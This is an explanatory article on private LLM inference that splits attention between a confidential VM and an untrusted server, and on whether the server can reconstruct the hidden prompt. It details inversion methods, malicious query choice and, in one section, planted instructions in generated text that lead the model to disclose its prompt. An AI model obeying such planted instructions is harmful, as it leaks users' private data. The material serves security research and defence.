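# Reconstructing a hidden prompt from a transformer's attention outputs and public key-value cache

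## How attention can be split between a private prompt and an untrusted server

Large language models mostly run on computers that the user does not control, so the user has to send the prompt to a provider. Private inference is the attempt to generate an answer without revealing the prompt to that provider. Some designs keep the prompt in a protected process that the provider cannot inspect, and leave most of the text generation to an ordinary, untrusted server. The process and the server must constantly exchange intermediate results. A *reconstruction attack* is an attempt to recover the prompt from those results by searching for an input that would have produced them.

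*Confidential Prompting* (Gim, Li and Zhong, 2024) proposes a design of this sort and describes a reconstruction attack on it and a defence. Whether the attack can succeed is disputed, and much of the dispute is about what exactly the server receives. That depends on how a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, handles text.

### Tokens, attention and the cache

A transformer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually with thirty thousand to a few hundred thousand entries. It then uses a table to replace each token with a vector of $d$ numbers, called the token's *embedding*, where $d$ is a few thousand in a mid-sized model. Stacking the embeddings of an $n$-token prompt as rows gives an $n \times d$ matrix $X$, the *prompt embedding*. Each row of $X$ matches an entry in the table, so anyone who has both $X$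 and the table can recover the prompt.

The matrix passes through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer uses attention to mix information between tokens, then processes each token's vector separately. A token's vector after a given layer is its *hidden state*, and the hidden states from one layer serve as $X$ for the next. So $X$ comes directly from the tokens only in the first layer. In later layers, each row also contains information about the tokens before it.

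Attention starts by multiplying $X$ by three matrices of weights, which the model acquired in training:

$$Q = XW_Q, \qquad K = XW_K, \qquad V = XW_V.$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the *queries*, *keys* and *values*, one of each per token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score: the higher it is, the more the second token contributes to the new vector for the first. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into weights by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

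$$Y = \mathrm{softmax}(QK^{T})V.$$

Written out for a single query $q$, with keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, this is

$$y = \frac{\sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i}\, v_i}{\sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i}}.$$

The denominator is the *normaliser*, $\gamma$. It looks like bookkeeping, but the split between the two machines depends on it.

Unlike the formulas above, most real models divide the scores by $\sqrt{d}$ before the softmax, as does *Hydragen* (2024), a paper on serving many requests that begin with the same text. Gim and colleagues leave this factor out, which is harmless because one can fold it into $W_Q$. Models also run several attention computations, called *heads*, in parallel in every layer. Each head has its own smaller weight matrices and its own softmax, and the layer joins the heads' outputs into one vector of length $d$. Everything below holds for each head separately.

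When a model generates text, each token's query is compared only with the keys of that token and earlier ones, so later tokens never change the keys and values of earlier tokens. The model can therefore compute these keys and values once, store them in a *key-value cache*, and reuse them for every later token. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole text again at every step. Generation has two phases. In the *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt at once and fills the cache at every layer. In the *decode*, it produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it computes one new query, key and value per layer and head, and compares the query with all the keys in the cache. *CryptoGen* (2026), which proposes a way to run the whole computation under encryption, identifies the growing cache as a main reason why private generation is harder than private classification,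 which runs the model only once. If a system cannot reuse the cache in encrypted form, the computation it needs grows with the square of the length.

### Hiding the prompt from the provider

An ordinary service receives the prompt as plain text, so users have to trust the provider not to inspect, store or misuse it. This matters when the prompt is sensitive, such as a patient's file that a hospital wants summarized or a law firm's draft contract. *CryptoGen* points out that the provider may also prefer not to see such data, since a breach would make it liable.

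*SpliTEE* (2026), a paper on a related design, reviews the main ways around the problem. Users can run a model on their own device, if the device is powerful enough and the provider will share the weights. They can remove or replace sensitive words before sending the prompt, though the model then answers a somewhat different prompt. Or the provider can compute on encrypted data, using homomorphic encryption (which allows arithmetic on numbers without decrypting them) or secure multiparty computation (in which several parties compute a result together without seeing each other's inputs). These cryptographic methods give strong guarantees but are still very slow for large models.

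Another way to protect the prompt is to use a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a computer set apart so that the machine's owner can neither observe nor alter what runs in it. Gim and colleagues use a form called a *confidential virtual machine*. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical server can run many of them. Normally the server's operator can read all of their memory, but in a confidential virtual machine the processor encrypts the memory, so the operator sees only ciphertext. The processor can also sign a statement of which software started inside, and the user's device can check this statement before it sends the prompt over an encrypted connection. Researchers have found flaws in this kind of hardware more than once, but a reconstruction attack does not depend on them. It uses only what the protected machine is designed to send out, so it applies even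 if the hardware works perfectly.

Gim and colleagues wanted to hide the prompt while keeping the model's output exactly the same, the weights secret from users, and the computation efficient. They therefore protect only the part of the computation that touches the prompt. Putting the entire model inside the confidential virtual machine would be simpler, but if each user had a separate machine, each machine would need to hold the full weights in memory throughout the conversation. The provider would then lose its main source of efficiency, which is processing tokens from many users in one batch with a single copy of the weights.

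Other designs divide the work differently. *SpliTEE* starts from an architecture in which the protected environment masks the inputs by adding random numbers, then sends the computationally intensive matrix multiplications to a faster, untrusted graphics processor. Talaria, the system in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), also sends the multiplications by the model's weights to the cloud under a mask, but keeps attention inside the confidential virtual machine. The cloud in Talaria never handles a true attention output, whereas in Gim and colleagues' design it handles one at every layer for every generated token.

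### Generating one token on two machines

*Secure Partitioned Decoding* (called secure multi-party decoding in the first version of the paper) divides the key-value cache at the point where the prompt ends and the answer begins. The *private cache* holds the keys and values of the prompt's tokens and is kept by the *private process*, a protected program inside the confidential virtual machine. The *public cache* holds the keys and values of the generated tokens and sits on the server. It is public only in that the server can read it. The latest version of the paper calls these the input KV cache and the output KV cache.

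Only the private process may touch the prompt, so the private process carries out the prefill and stores the keys and values from every layer. After that the private cache stays fixed, because later tokens cannot affect it. The server takes over for the decode. Suppose it has just produced a token and wants the next. In each layer the following happens:

1. The server takes the newest token's hidden state (in the first layer, the token's embedding) and computes a query $q$, a key and a value from it. It adds the key and the value to the public cache.
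2. It sends $q$ to the private process.
3. The private process compares $q$ with the keys in the private cache, and returns the resulting average of the prompt's values, $A_{pvt}$, with its normaliser, $\gamma_{pvt}$.
4. The server does the same with the public cache and gets $A_{pub}$ and $\gamma_{pub}$.
5. The server merges the two results into the full attention output $Y$, completes the rest of the layer, and moves on to the next one with the new hidden state.

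After the last layer, the server turns the final hidden state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, picks one, and repeats the process for the next token. The exchanges must happen in sequence because each layer's query, after the first, depends on the merged output of the previous layer.

The paper's list of steps mentions only $A_{pvt}$ in the reply. But the reply must also include the normaliser $\gamma_{pvt}$, because the server cannot do the merge without it and the traffic the paper reports is exactly one number more than $A_{pvt}$ alone would need. An attacker therefore gets slightly more information than the list suggests.

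### Why the merged result is exact

The split would be of little use if it changed the answer. It does not, because of a short identity that Gim and colleagues state as a theorem. For one query $q$, define

$$\gamma_{pvt} = \sum_{i \in pvt} e^{q\cdot k_i}, \qquad A_{pvt} = \frac{1}{\gamma_{pvt}} \sum_{i \in pvt} e^{q\cdot k_i}\, v_i,$$

where the sums run over the prompt's tokens, and define $\gamma_{pub}$ and $A_{pub}$ in the same way over the generated tokens. Then

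$$Y = \frac{\gamma_{pvt}A_{pvt} + \gamma_{pub}A_{pub}}{\gamma_{pvt} + \gamma_{pub}}.$$

The proof starts by multiplying each output by its own normaliser. The product $\gamma_{pvt}A_{pvt}$ is the sum of $e^{q\cdot k_i} v_i$ over the prompt, and $\gamma_{pub}A_{pub}$ is the same sum over the generated tokens. Their total is the sum over all tokens, which is the numerator of ordinary attention, and the two normalisers add up to its denominator. The result is exact and holds for any division of the tokens into two groups.

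A small example shows why the server needs the normaliser as well as the output. Suppose a prompt has two tokens whose exponentials for the current query are 3 and 1, with values $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The private process returns $A_{pvt} = (0.75, 0.25)$ and $\gamma_{pvt} = 4$. Suppose also that there is one generated token, with exponential 4 and value $(1,1)$, so that $A_{pub} = (1,1)$ and $\gamma_{pub} = 4$. The merge gives $(0.875, 0.625)$, the same result as ordinary attention over all three tokens. If the prompt's exponentials had been 30 and 10, $A_{pvt}$ would have been the same, but the prompt would have had ten elevenths of the weight in the result instead of half. The server needs $\gamma_{pvt}$ to distinguish these cases, because it measures how strongly the prompt as a whole responded to the query.

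The identity predates its use for privacy. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024), which spreads one long text over many processors, traces it to a 2018 paper by Milakov and Gimelshein on computing softmax in a single pass, and then to FlashAttention, a widely used method that computes attention block by block to save memory traffic. *Hydragen* proves it again to share the cache of a common opening between requests. *Context Memorization for Efficient Long Context Generation* (2026) calls the pair of output and normaliser an *attention state*, and notes that merging these states block by block recovers exactly the attention over the whole text. Engineers only gain from this, but it has a drawback for privacy, because the pair $(A_{pvt}, \gamma_{pvt})$ completely summarises what the prompt contributes to the answer for that query. The server needs nothing more to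 generate text as if it had the prompt.

Exponentials grow fast, and the common 16-bit number format cannot store anything above about $e^{11}$. Implementations therefore subtract the largest score from all scores before taking exponentials, which leaves the softmax unchanged. Gim and colleagues do the same. When two machines subtract different maxima, they have to correct for the difference when they merge their results. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* does so by passing on the logarithm of the normaliser, which is still a single number.

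### How much data crosses the boundary

Each round requires $2d+1$ numbers: $d$ for the query, $d$ for the private attention output, and one for the normaliser. A model with several heads has one normaliser for each head, so the exact count in a layer is $2d$ plus the number of heads.

For example, Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has $d = 4096$, with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. For each generated token, the query contains 4,096 numbers per layer and the reply contains 4,128. The total is 8,224 numbers per layer and about 263,000 across all layers, or roughly half a megabyte at 16 bits per number.

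 Over an answer of 500 tokens the server collects some 66 million numbers that the private process computed from the prompt.

A reply is the same size for a prompt of ten tokens as for one of ten thousand, because attention averages over all the tokens before anything leaves the private process. This reduces the amount of data the protocol has to send. For a prompt of a thousand tokens, the same model's private cache takes up about half a gigabyte, and none of it has to leave the private process. The size of the messages also doesn't reveal the length of the prompt, although the time the private process takes to reply might.

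### What the server ends up with

The papers on this protocol call $A_{pvt}$ the private attention *score*, which is confusing because in most writing on transformers a score is the single number $q\cdot k_i$ that links a query to one key. $A_{pvt}$ is an attention *output*, a vector that blends the contributions of all the prompt's tokens. The difference matters for privacy because the server could recover the keys from scores by solving linear equations, but it cannot do this with outputs. If the private process returned one score per prompt token, each score would be a linear equation in that token's unknown key, and the server could solve for every key after as many independent queries as a key has entries.

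Since the server runs the whole decode apart from step 3, it has quite a lot to work with:

- the model's weights, including the table of embeddings
- every query it has sent, at every layer and head
- every reply, that is, $A_{pvt}$ and $\gamma_{pvt}$ for each of those queries
- the generated tokens, and so the full text of the answer
- the public cache, along with the hidden states from which it computed that cache

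It does not have the prompt, the prompt's hidden states, the private cache, or the individual scores and weights that went into each reply.

Secure Partitioned Decoding hides the prompt but not the reply. If a user asks the model to correct the spelling in a letter, the server can read nearly the whole letter in the output, and protecting the attention computation can't prevent this. The public cache can also carry information about the prompt, though less obviously. Its first-layer entries depend only on the generated tokens, but from the second layer on, the server computes them from hidden states that already include the prompt's contribution.

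Gim and colleagues assume that the server is *honest-but-curious*, meaning that it follows the protocol but keeps everything it sees and may analyse it indefinitely. The assumption is common in cryptography, and the prompt's privacy depends heavily on it here, because a server that broke the protocol could send any query. With a query of all zeros, every exponential equals one, so $\gamma_{pvt}$ is the number of tokens in the prompt and $A_{pvt}$ is the plain average of their values. A query vector with a very large norm reveals more, because the softmax then puts nearly all the weight on the token whose key matches best, and the reply is almost exactly that token's value vector. In the first layer of many models, a value vector depends only on the token, so the server could identify the token by comparing the reply with the values of every entry in the vocabulary. By changing the direction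 of the query, it could pick out one token after another.

An honest-but-curious server has only the queries that arise as the model generates its answer, and most of the attention outputs it gets back blend many tokens. To recover the prompt, it has to find a single set of embeddings that would have produced all of those outputs.

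## The view that a powerful attacker can solve for the prompt

When Gim and colleagues first published their protocol, in September 2024, they believed that Secure Partitioned Decoding would protect the prompt from an ordinary attacker, but that one with unlimited memory and computing power could solve for it. They still held this view in the third version of the paper, but later changed it. In the third version, both attackers are honest-but-curious and see the same messages, and they differ only in how much work they can do on what they have stored. The paper adds a second defence against the stronger attacker, in which the private process handles decoy prompts beside the real one. An attacker who solved for the prompt would then still have to tell it apart from the decoys.

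The case for this view consists of two equations and some reasons to think an attacker could solve them. Neither version includes an attempt at the attack. The experiments in the third version measure decoy quality and system speed.

### Fitting the private attention outputs

The simpler equation concerns a single attention layer. The attacker looks for a matrix $X'$ such that

$$\left\| A_{pvt} - \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(Q\,(X'W_K)^{T}\right)(X'W_V) \right\| = 0.$$

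The server knows everything in it except $X'$:

- $Q$ is the stack of queries that the server has sent, with one row per generated token.
- $A_{pvt}$ is the stack of private attention outputs it got back, in the same order.
- $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the layer's weight matrices for keys and values.
- $X'$ is the attacker's guess at the prompt embedding, with one row per prompt token.

If the guess is right, $X'W_K$ gives the keys in the private cache and $X'W_V$ gives the values. The softmax term is then what the private process would have returned for those queries. The double bars stand for the size of the difference between the real and predicted replies, usually the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This size is zero only if every number in every reply matches. The true $X$ gives zero, apart from rounding errors.

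The equation leaves out the length of the prompt. $X'$ needs a definite number of rows, so a real attacker has to try different lengths or estimate the length from how long the private process takes to reply. The equation also leaves out the normaliser $\gamma_{pvt}$, which the server receives. This second omission makes the attack look weaker than it is, because the attacker could use the normaliser to reject some wrong guesses that happen to reproduce the averages.

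The equation also doesn't account for word order. Shuffling the rows of $X'$ shuffles the keys and values together and leaves their weighted average unchanged, so in the first layer, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would fit equally well. Most current models avoid this ambiguity with *rotary position embeddings*, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study of attackers who obtain the key-value cache itself, includes the rotation in its formulas. The server knows the angles, so it could add them to the equation above, which would make the equation slightly longer but give the attacker a way to recover the order of the tokens.

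### How a fit would proceed

Gim and colleagues don't specify a method for solving the equation. The usual way to solve one like it is to start from a guess and improve it step by step:

1. Choose a starting $X'$, for example at random.
2. Compute the replies that the private process would have sent if $X'$ were the prompt embedding.
3. Measure the difference from the real replies over all the recorded queries.
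4. Work out how the error would change with a small change in each entry of $X'$, and move all the entries a little in the direction that reduces it.
5. Repeat until the error is close to zero, then replace each row of $X'$ with the nearest entry in the embedding table.

The fourth step is *gradient descent*, the method developers use to train the models. Here it changes the text instead of the weights.

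An example with two-dimensional embeddings shows why the attacker needs many queries. Suppose the keys and values both equal the embeddings, and the vocabulary has three tokens: $a = (1,0)$, $b = (0,1)$ and $c = (1,1)$. The secret prompt is $a\,b$. The server sends the query $(1.1, 0)$. The exponentials of its dot products with $a$ and $b$ are about 3 and 1, so the server receives $(0.75, 0.25)$.

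From this reply alone, the attacker can find a wrong prompt that fits perfectly. A prompt with a single token whose embedding is $(0.75, 0.25)$ would give the same reply, since an average over one token is that token's value. The second query, $(0, 1.1)$, rules out this guess. The real prompt gives $(0.25, 0.75)$, but the one-token prompt still gives $(0.75, 0.25)$, an error of about 0.71.

Now suppose the attacker tries the rows $(0.9, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.8)$. The predicted replies are about $(0.67, 0.38)$ and $(0.37, 0.60)$, which are nearer but too even, so the next step would push the two rows apart. The attacker could also stop here, because the first row is already closest to $a$ and the second to $b$, and putting the exact embeddings of $a$ and $b$ into the equation brings the error to zero. So the fit only has to be close enough to identify the right tokens, which the attacker can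 then check exactly.

Recovering a prompt from what a model computed from it is commonly called *prompt inversion*, and published attacks of this kind use much the same procedure. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it where several parties each run some of a model's layers and pass on the intermediate results. The attack first treats the unknown input as continuous vectors, because searching directly over tokens is difficult. As it adjusts these vectors, a term derived from the embedding table constrains them. It then chooses tokens from candidates whose embeddings lie near the recovered vectors, taking into account which ones make coherent text. This last step relies on people mostly writing sensible sentences, information that neither of Gim and colleagues' equations includes.

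An attacker can also search over tokens from the start. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) tries to recover a model's exact input from its outputs using *discrete optimisation*, which means searching over separate options instead of a continuous range. It scores candidate inputs with a function designed to be lowest only at the true input. The method requires the model's weights, as does the attack in *Confidential Prompting*.

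Many real models rescale each embedding before the first attention layer, so the attacker has to rescale the embedding table in the same way before matching rows to tokens. Luo and colleagues point out that newer models such as Llama 3 also compress keys and values into fewer numbers than an embedding has. Many different rows then produce the same key and value, so the attacker cannot recover the original row by algebra alone. But the vocabulary is finite, so the attacker can compute the key and value for every token in the table and compare them with those in the cache.

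### Adding the public cache

The stronger equation replaces the private attention output with the full attention output $Y$, which the server computes itself when it merges the two halves:

$$\left\| Y - \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(Q \begin{bmatrix} X'W_K \\ K_{pub} \end{bmatrix}^{T}\right) \begin{bmatrix} X'W_V \\ V_{pub} \end{bmatrix} \right\| = 0.$$

$K_{pub}$ and $V_{pub}$ are the keys and values in the public cache. The square brackets mean that the attacker stacks the guessed keys on top of the known keys, and does the same with the values, to form a cache for the whole text. As before, if $X'$ is right, running the recorded queries against this combined cache reproduces every $Y$ that the server saw.

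The unknown is the same matrix as in the simpler equation, and the public cache adds no other unknowns. The cache grows during generation, so the attacker must pair each query with the public keys and values that existed when the server sent it. Otherwise the predicted output would include tokens the model had not yet written. This equation is stronger than the simpler one because $Y$ also depends on the total weight on the prompt relative to the generated tokens, information that $A_{pvt}$ alone does not contain.

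In the small example, the prompt $a\,b$ had exponentials of 3 and 1 for the first query. Suppose the one generated token is $c$, whose exponential for that query is 3. The merged output is then $(6/7, 4/7)$, or about $(0.86, 0.57)$. The one-token guess $(0.75, 0.25)$, which matched the first reply exactly, has an exponential of about 2.3 and would give $(0.89, 0.68)$, so the attacker can reject it after a single query.

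### What changes in deeper layers

Both equations apply to any layer, with that layer's own weights, queries and outputs. If the attacker solves them for the first layer, the rows of $X'$ directly identify the tokens. In later layers, the rows are hidden states, which the attacker can't look up in a table because the same word has a different hidden state in every context.

Luo and colleagues face the same obstacle with a stolen cache. They note that turning hidden states back into text requires a separately trained model, which adds to the attacker's work and makes the recovered text less accurate.

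Luo and colleagues get around this with what they call a *collision attack*, which tests guesses instead of computing backwards from the internal vectors. The attacker runs a candidate token through a copy of the model and compares the resulting cache entry with the stolen one. This works at any layer. The server in Secure Partitioned Decoding could do something similar, since it has the weights and the prompt's hidden states depend only on the prompt. It could run a complete guess through the model, predict the replies at every layer and compare them with its records. In Llama 2 7B, one guessed prompt would have to account for the replies in all 32 layers. Only the tokens would be unknown, instead of the 32 matrices that are unknown when the attacker treats each layer separately.

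But Luo and colleagues' attacker has a much easier job, because a cache holds a separate entry for each token and the attacker can find the tokens one at a time, in order. The replies in Secure Partitioned Decoding blend all the prompt's tokens, so the server has no separate record to check a guess at the first token against.

### Black-box and semi-black-box attacks

Gim and colleagues call these "(semi) black-box" attacks. In security research, a *black-box* attacker sees only a system's inputs and outputs. Here the system is the private process, so a black-box attacker would use only the queries and the replies. A *semi-black-box* attacker also uses known internals of the model, such as the weights and the public cache, but still cannot look inside the private process.

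The paper does not specify which label belongs to which equation. Both equations contain $W_K$ and $W_V$, so an attacker needs the weights to write down either one, and both are semi-black-box under the definitions above. The labels may instead refer to the public cache, in which case the first equation would be black-box and the second semi-black-box. The distinction hardly matters for the protocol, because the server runs the model and must have the weights.

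Other researchers use different labels for similar knowledge, so comparing results across papers requires checking what each attacker has. Luo and colleagues describe a "gray-box" attacker who has the weights and the cache but cannot observe the temporary results inside the graphics processor. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, includes a "semi-white-box" attack on split learning, in which two parties train a model together and exchange intermediate results. That attacker doesn't have the exact weights, but relies on fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) leaving a model close to its published starting point. The server in Secure Partitioned Decoding has more information about the weights than this attacker does, although its label, "semi-black-box", suggests that it has less.

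### Why the authors expected the attack to work

Their first reason is that generation can supply an unlimited number of observations, and a fit needs many. The private cache never changes during generation, so every reply is a new measurement of the same unknown prompt.

To solve for $X'$, the attacker might need roughly as many equations as unknowns. For a 1,000-token prompt in Llama 2 7B, $X'$ has 1,000 rows of 4,096 entries, and each private attention output in the first layer supplies 4,096 equations. If the rows of $X'$ can be any vectors, the answer must therefore be about as long as the prompt, or 1,000 tokens. A long answer to a short prompt easily meets this requirement, while a one-paragraph summary of a long document falls far short. The attacker can manage with a shorter answer by requiring every row to match a real token or by also using the deeper layers.

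In the third version, however, an honest-but-curious server cannot collect data without limit, because the confidential virtual machine picks each token and generation stops when the model produces the end-of-text marker. Some observations can also be redundant. In the first layer, the query depends only on the newest token and its position. Under the paper's equations, which leave out positions, the word "the" produces the same query and the same reply each time it appears in the answer, so only the first occurrence is useful. With rotary position embeddings, each occurrence adds information because its distance to the prompt's tokens has changed. In deeper layers, the queries vary with the context either way.

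The second reason appears only in the third version. An attacker could try to infer the prompt from the response text alone, but Gim and colleagues consider this usually less effective than solving the stronger equation. The response shows only which token came next, while the full attention output reflects the *next-token distribution*, the probabilities the model gave to all the tokens it could have chosen.

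*PTP* (2026) describes how an attacker can reconstruct a likely prompt from the response alone, using a model trained to run in reverse. The attacker feeds in the response from the last token to the first, and the model generates a prompt in the same backward order. The attacker then gives this prompt to the original model and checks whether it produces the same response, or one with the same meaning. This check cannot distinguish between prompts that lead to the same answer, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Name the French capital", both of which produce "Paris". The attention outputs for these two prompts would almost certainly differ, and the attacker could use that difference to tell which one was used.

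Some experimental evidence suggests that a little information beyond the generated text helps an attacker considerably. *GPT, But Backwards* reports reasonable rates of reconstruction even when the attacker sees only the highest *logit* (the raw score a model gives a token before turning the scores into probabilities) at each step. That is one number per generated token, whereas the server gets thousands per layer from the private process. The comparison favours Gim and colleagues' argument, but the result concerns a model's final outputs, and having more numbers does not guarantee that an attacker can use them.

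An attacker with unlimited computing power would avoid some of these difficulties. It would not need gradient descent, which can get stuck on a wrong answer. Prompts consist of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the attacker could list every possible prompt up to some length, compute the outputs for each and keep the ones that match. With a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about $10^{45}$ prompts of ten tokens, which is too many for any real computer but not for the attacker that the paper imagines. The true prompt would be among the matches, but it would be the only one only if the outputs preserve enough information about the prompt, which neither version proves.

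## The view that attention outputs discard too much to be reversed

In the fourth version of their paper, Gim and colleagues argue that the private attention outputs retain too little of the prompt for an attacker to reconstruct it, as long as the server follows the protocol. They no longer describe an attacker who solves for the prompt. The fifth version, which names the system Petridish and dates from November 2025 at the earliest, keeps this argument. The system still splits attention in the same way, so the change is in how much Gim and colleagues think the server's messages reveal.

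### The argument from information loss

Gim and colleagues divide what the server learns into the response text and the private attention outputs. They argue briefly that attention is an "information-losing map" that filters out much of the prompt and keeps what the model needs to produce the next token, so an attacker typically can't reverse the outputs unless someone has chosen the queries for that purpose.

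They offer no proof or measurement, but the way attention works makes the claim somewhat plausible. A single reply is far smaller than the cache it summarises. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B, the private cache holds about 8.2 million numbers in each layer, while the reply to one query contains 4,128, or about one for every 2,000 in the cache. A great many different caches would produce the same reply.

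The softmax also discards some tokens much more thoroughly than others. If a prompt token scores 12 points below the best match for a query, its weight is at most $e^{-12}$, or about six millionths. Rounding to 16 bits will usually erase a contribution that small. The token could then be almost any other word that matches the query equally badly, and the output visible to the server would be the same.

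Which tokens match well depends on the queries, which an honest server doesn't choose. Suppose a hospital asks which drugs a patient takes, and the patient's record also contains a home address. The queries that arise while the model lists the drugs are unlikely to match the address well, so the address may barely affect the replies.

This reasoning is strongest when applied to a single reply. The server collects replies from every head and layer for each generated token, and one reply may keep information that another loses. The argument therefore still needs a reason to think that all the replies together discard too much to recover the prompt.

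It is also unclear how strong a claim the authors intend. If the information is gone, even unlimited computing power can't bring it back. Yet the fourth version warns that more advanced reconstruction attacks may emerge and defeat the protocol, which would be possible only if the server's records still contained enough of the prompt. The authors probably mean that the records may contain the prompt in some form, but nobody has a workable way to extract it. That reading is compatible with the earlier view that only an attacker with unlimited resources would succeed.

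### What the later versions removed

In the fourth version, the security analysis drops the two attack equations and the attacker with unlimited resources, and uses the information-loss argument instead. The decoys remain, but now as a precaution against attacks that don't exist yet.

In the fourth version, Gim and colleagues also consider what would happen if an attacker could reconstruct prompts. Without decoys, they write, the attacker would need to reconstruct only one prompt and could be confident it was the right one.

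In the fourth version, the decoys could still provide some protection if the information-loss argument was wrong. Petridish has no decoys, so if an honest-but-curious server can reverse the attention outputs, nothing else hides the prompt from it. According to the fifth version, which discusses obfuscation methods of this kind as related work, they usually require a lot of extra computation and are vulnerable to statistical analysis.

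### Instructions planted in the generated text

Gim and colleagues make an exception for queries that an attacker has chosen. The server computes its queries from the text generated so far, so it could influence them by planting instructions in that text. If those instructions led the model to disclose its prompt, attention would carry more of the prompt's content into the private outputs. The model might also repeat the prompt in its answer, where the server could read it. Gim and colleagues consider this attack more promising than trying to reverse the outputs of an honest run.

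The first reply is that such a server would no longer be honest-but-curious. In an ordinary service, the provider can read prompts from memory without anyone noticing. Under the protocol, it would have to tamper with the generation to read them, and a rational provider would not want to risk detection.

Their other reply is that the user's side could monitor attention. They suggest combining their system with Attention Tracker, a published method that detects injected instructions by how they shift a model's attention. They have not tested the combination, and the split between the private process and the server makes it harder. The private process can see how a query distributes its weight among the prompt's tokens, but not how much weight goes to the generated text, because $\gamma_{pub}$ stays on the server. To detect attention moving from the prompt to the generated text, the monitor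 would need $\gamma_{pub}$, which only the server can supply, and the server is the party under suspicion.

Some honest requests affect attention in a similar way. To translate a letter, a model has to attend to each part of it in turn, even without a planted instruction. The private outputs then probably contain much more information about the prompt than when the model answers a narrow question about the letter.

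### How much the response text gives away

Gim and colleagues measured the speed of their system, Petridish, but did not try to attack it. For security, they cite a study of attacks on response text. That study can support only half of their case, because its attackers never see an attention output.

Tan, Shen and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks on In-The-Wild Prompts*, asked whether someone who sees a model's answer can work out the prompt. They suspected that earlier attacks had seemed effective because researchers tested them on unrealistically simple prompts. The average prompt length ranges from 7 to 23 words across three research datasets used for such tests, but is 77 words in a collection of 15,140 prompts that real users had shared on Reddit, Discord and various websites.

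From this collection, they removed attempts to get around a model's safety rules, templates with blanks, prompts of fewer than five words, and prompts longer than the answers they produced. They then drew 421 at random from the remaining 1,855. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo answered each one, and the attacks used the same model to guess the prompts.

Tan and colleagues tested three existing attacks. The simplest is to ask the model what prompt would lead to the answer. DORY looks for keywords in the answer, using the probability the model gave each token. PRSA writes a draft prompt, compares the answer it produces with the real one, and looks for features that prompts of the same category share. They then built a fourth attack, T-GPS, which revises a draft prompt over several rounds. In each round, a language model describes how the draft's answer differs from the real answer and changes the draft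 accordingly.

None of the attacks recovered the wording well. On METEOR, which measures shared wording from 0 to 1 and gives credit for synonyms, the existing attacks scored between 0.157 and 0.207, and T-GPS scored 0.253. On BLEU, which counts exact matches of words and short phrases, no attack scored above 0.035.

The attacks recovered meaning better than wording, scoring about 0.78 to 0.80 for sentence similarity. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) omits such scores from its comparison because they tend to be high for every method. But an example from Tan and colleagues shows that a leak can be serious even when the wording score is low. The real prompt asked at length for a stand-up routine that would use satire to undermine Putin's propaganda among Russians. The attack recovered a single sentence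 asking for a comedy routine that makes fun of Putin and Russian politics. Its BLEU score was only 0.020, but a Russian comedian would still consider this a breach of privacy. Wording may matter more for a medical record, where the name and dates can be more important than the gist.

Tan and colleagues trace most of the failures to ambiguity, since prompts with very different amounts of detail can lead to the same answer. One prompt asked for a new university course on any topic, and the model described a course on the future of work. T-GPS then recovered a prompt asking for that particular course. Replacing GPT-3.5-turbo with a better attack model, GPT-4-turbo, did not solve this problem. The METEOR score for reproducing the answer rose from 0.440 to 0.586, but the score for the prompt rose only from 0.253 to 0.260.

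This is good evidence that response text alone often isn't enough to determine the exact prompt. But the study's attacker finds an answer on social media and, in most of the attacks, has only that text. The server in Petridish has the model's weights and every intermediate result of the decode as well. The study also excluded prompts longer than their answers, which ruled out summaries of long documents, an obvious use for a private service. Such prompts would probably be even harder to recover from the text, but the study doesn't test this.

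### Newer attacks on a model's outputs

Ye, Hu and colleagues recover considerably more from response text in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (AAAI 2026). Their attack, Inv2A, is based on the idea that a model that can turn prompts into answers already contains much of what is needed to turn answers back into prompts. They train a small network to convert an answer into vectors, then feed these to the original model in place of text, and the model writes out the prompt. This requires the model's weights, which the server in Petridish has.

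Each of eight datasets of user prompts supplied 15,000 prompts for training and 500 for testing. With Llama 2 7B Chat as the target, Inv2A recovered 10.4% of the test prompts exactly from a single answer, while the best earlier methods in the comparison recovered about 4%. Inv2A's average BLEU score was 41.8 out of 100. The best score in the study by Tan and colleagues is equivalent to 3.5 on the same scale.

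Much of this gap comes from the prompts. Tan and colleagues consider three of the eight datasets unlike real use. Inv2A's scores also fall as prompts get longer, and only 0.4% of the prompts have around 120 words. Ye and colleagues also tried to recover *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, which are typically long and detailed. The attack could use several answers to different questions, but it recovered only 0.4% of them exactly. Ye and colleagues name abstract prompts, and prompts that share an answer with others, as a remaining obstacle, much as Tan and colleagues do.

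The performance of the backward-running model in *PTP* also depends on the setting. It reached a BLEU score of 63 on short prompts to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, but only 17 on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, which divides text into different tokens. *GPT, But Backwards* concludes that no existing method reliably recovers a model's input from its output text or logits alone, and these results are still consistent with that.

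However, the server has the next-token probabilities at every step as well as the text. Gim and colleagues omit these probabilities from their list of what the server learns, but Nazir and colleagues found that the probabilities reveal far more than the text does. Their attack, PILS, trains a separate model to recover the prompt from the probabilities over many steps. To keep the input small, they use the fact that a full set of probabilities contains no more information than the language model's final hidden state, which has only a few thousand entries. The server already has this hidden state, whereas an outside attacker has to reconstruct an equivalent from the probabilities.

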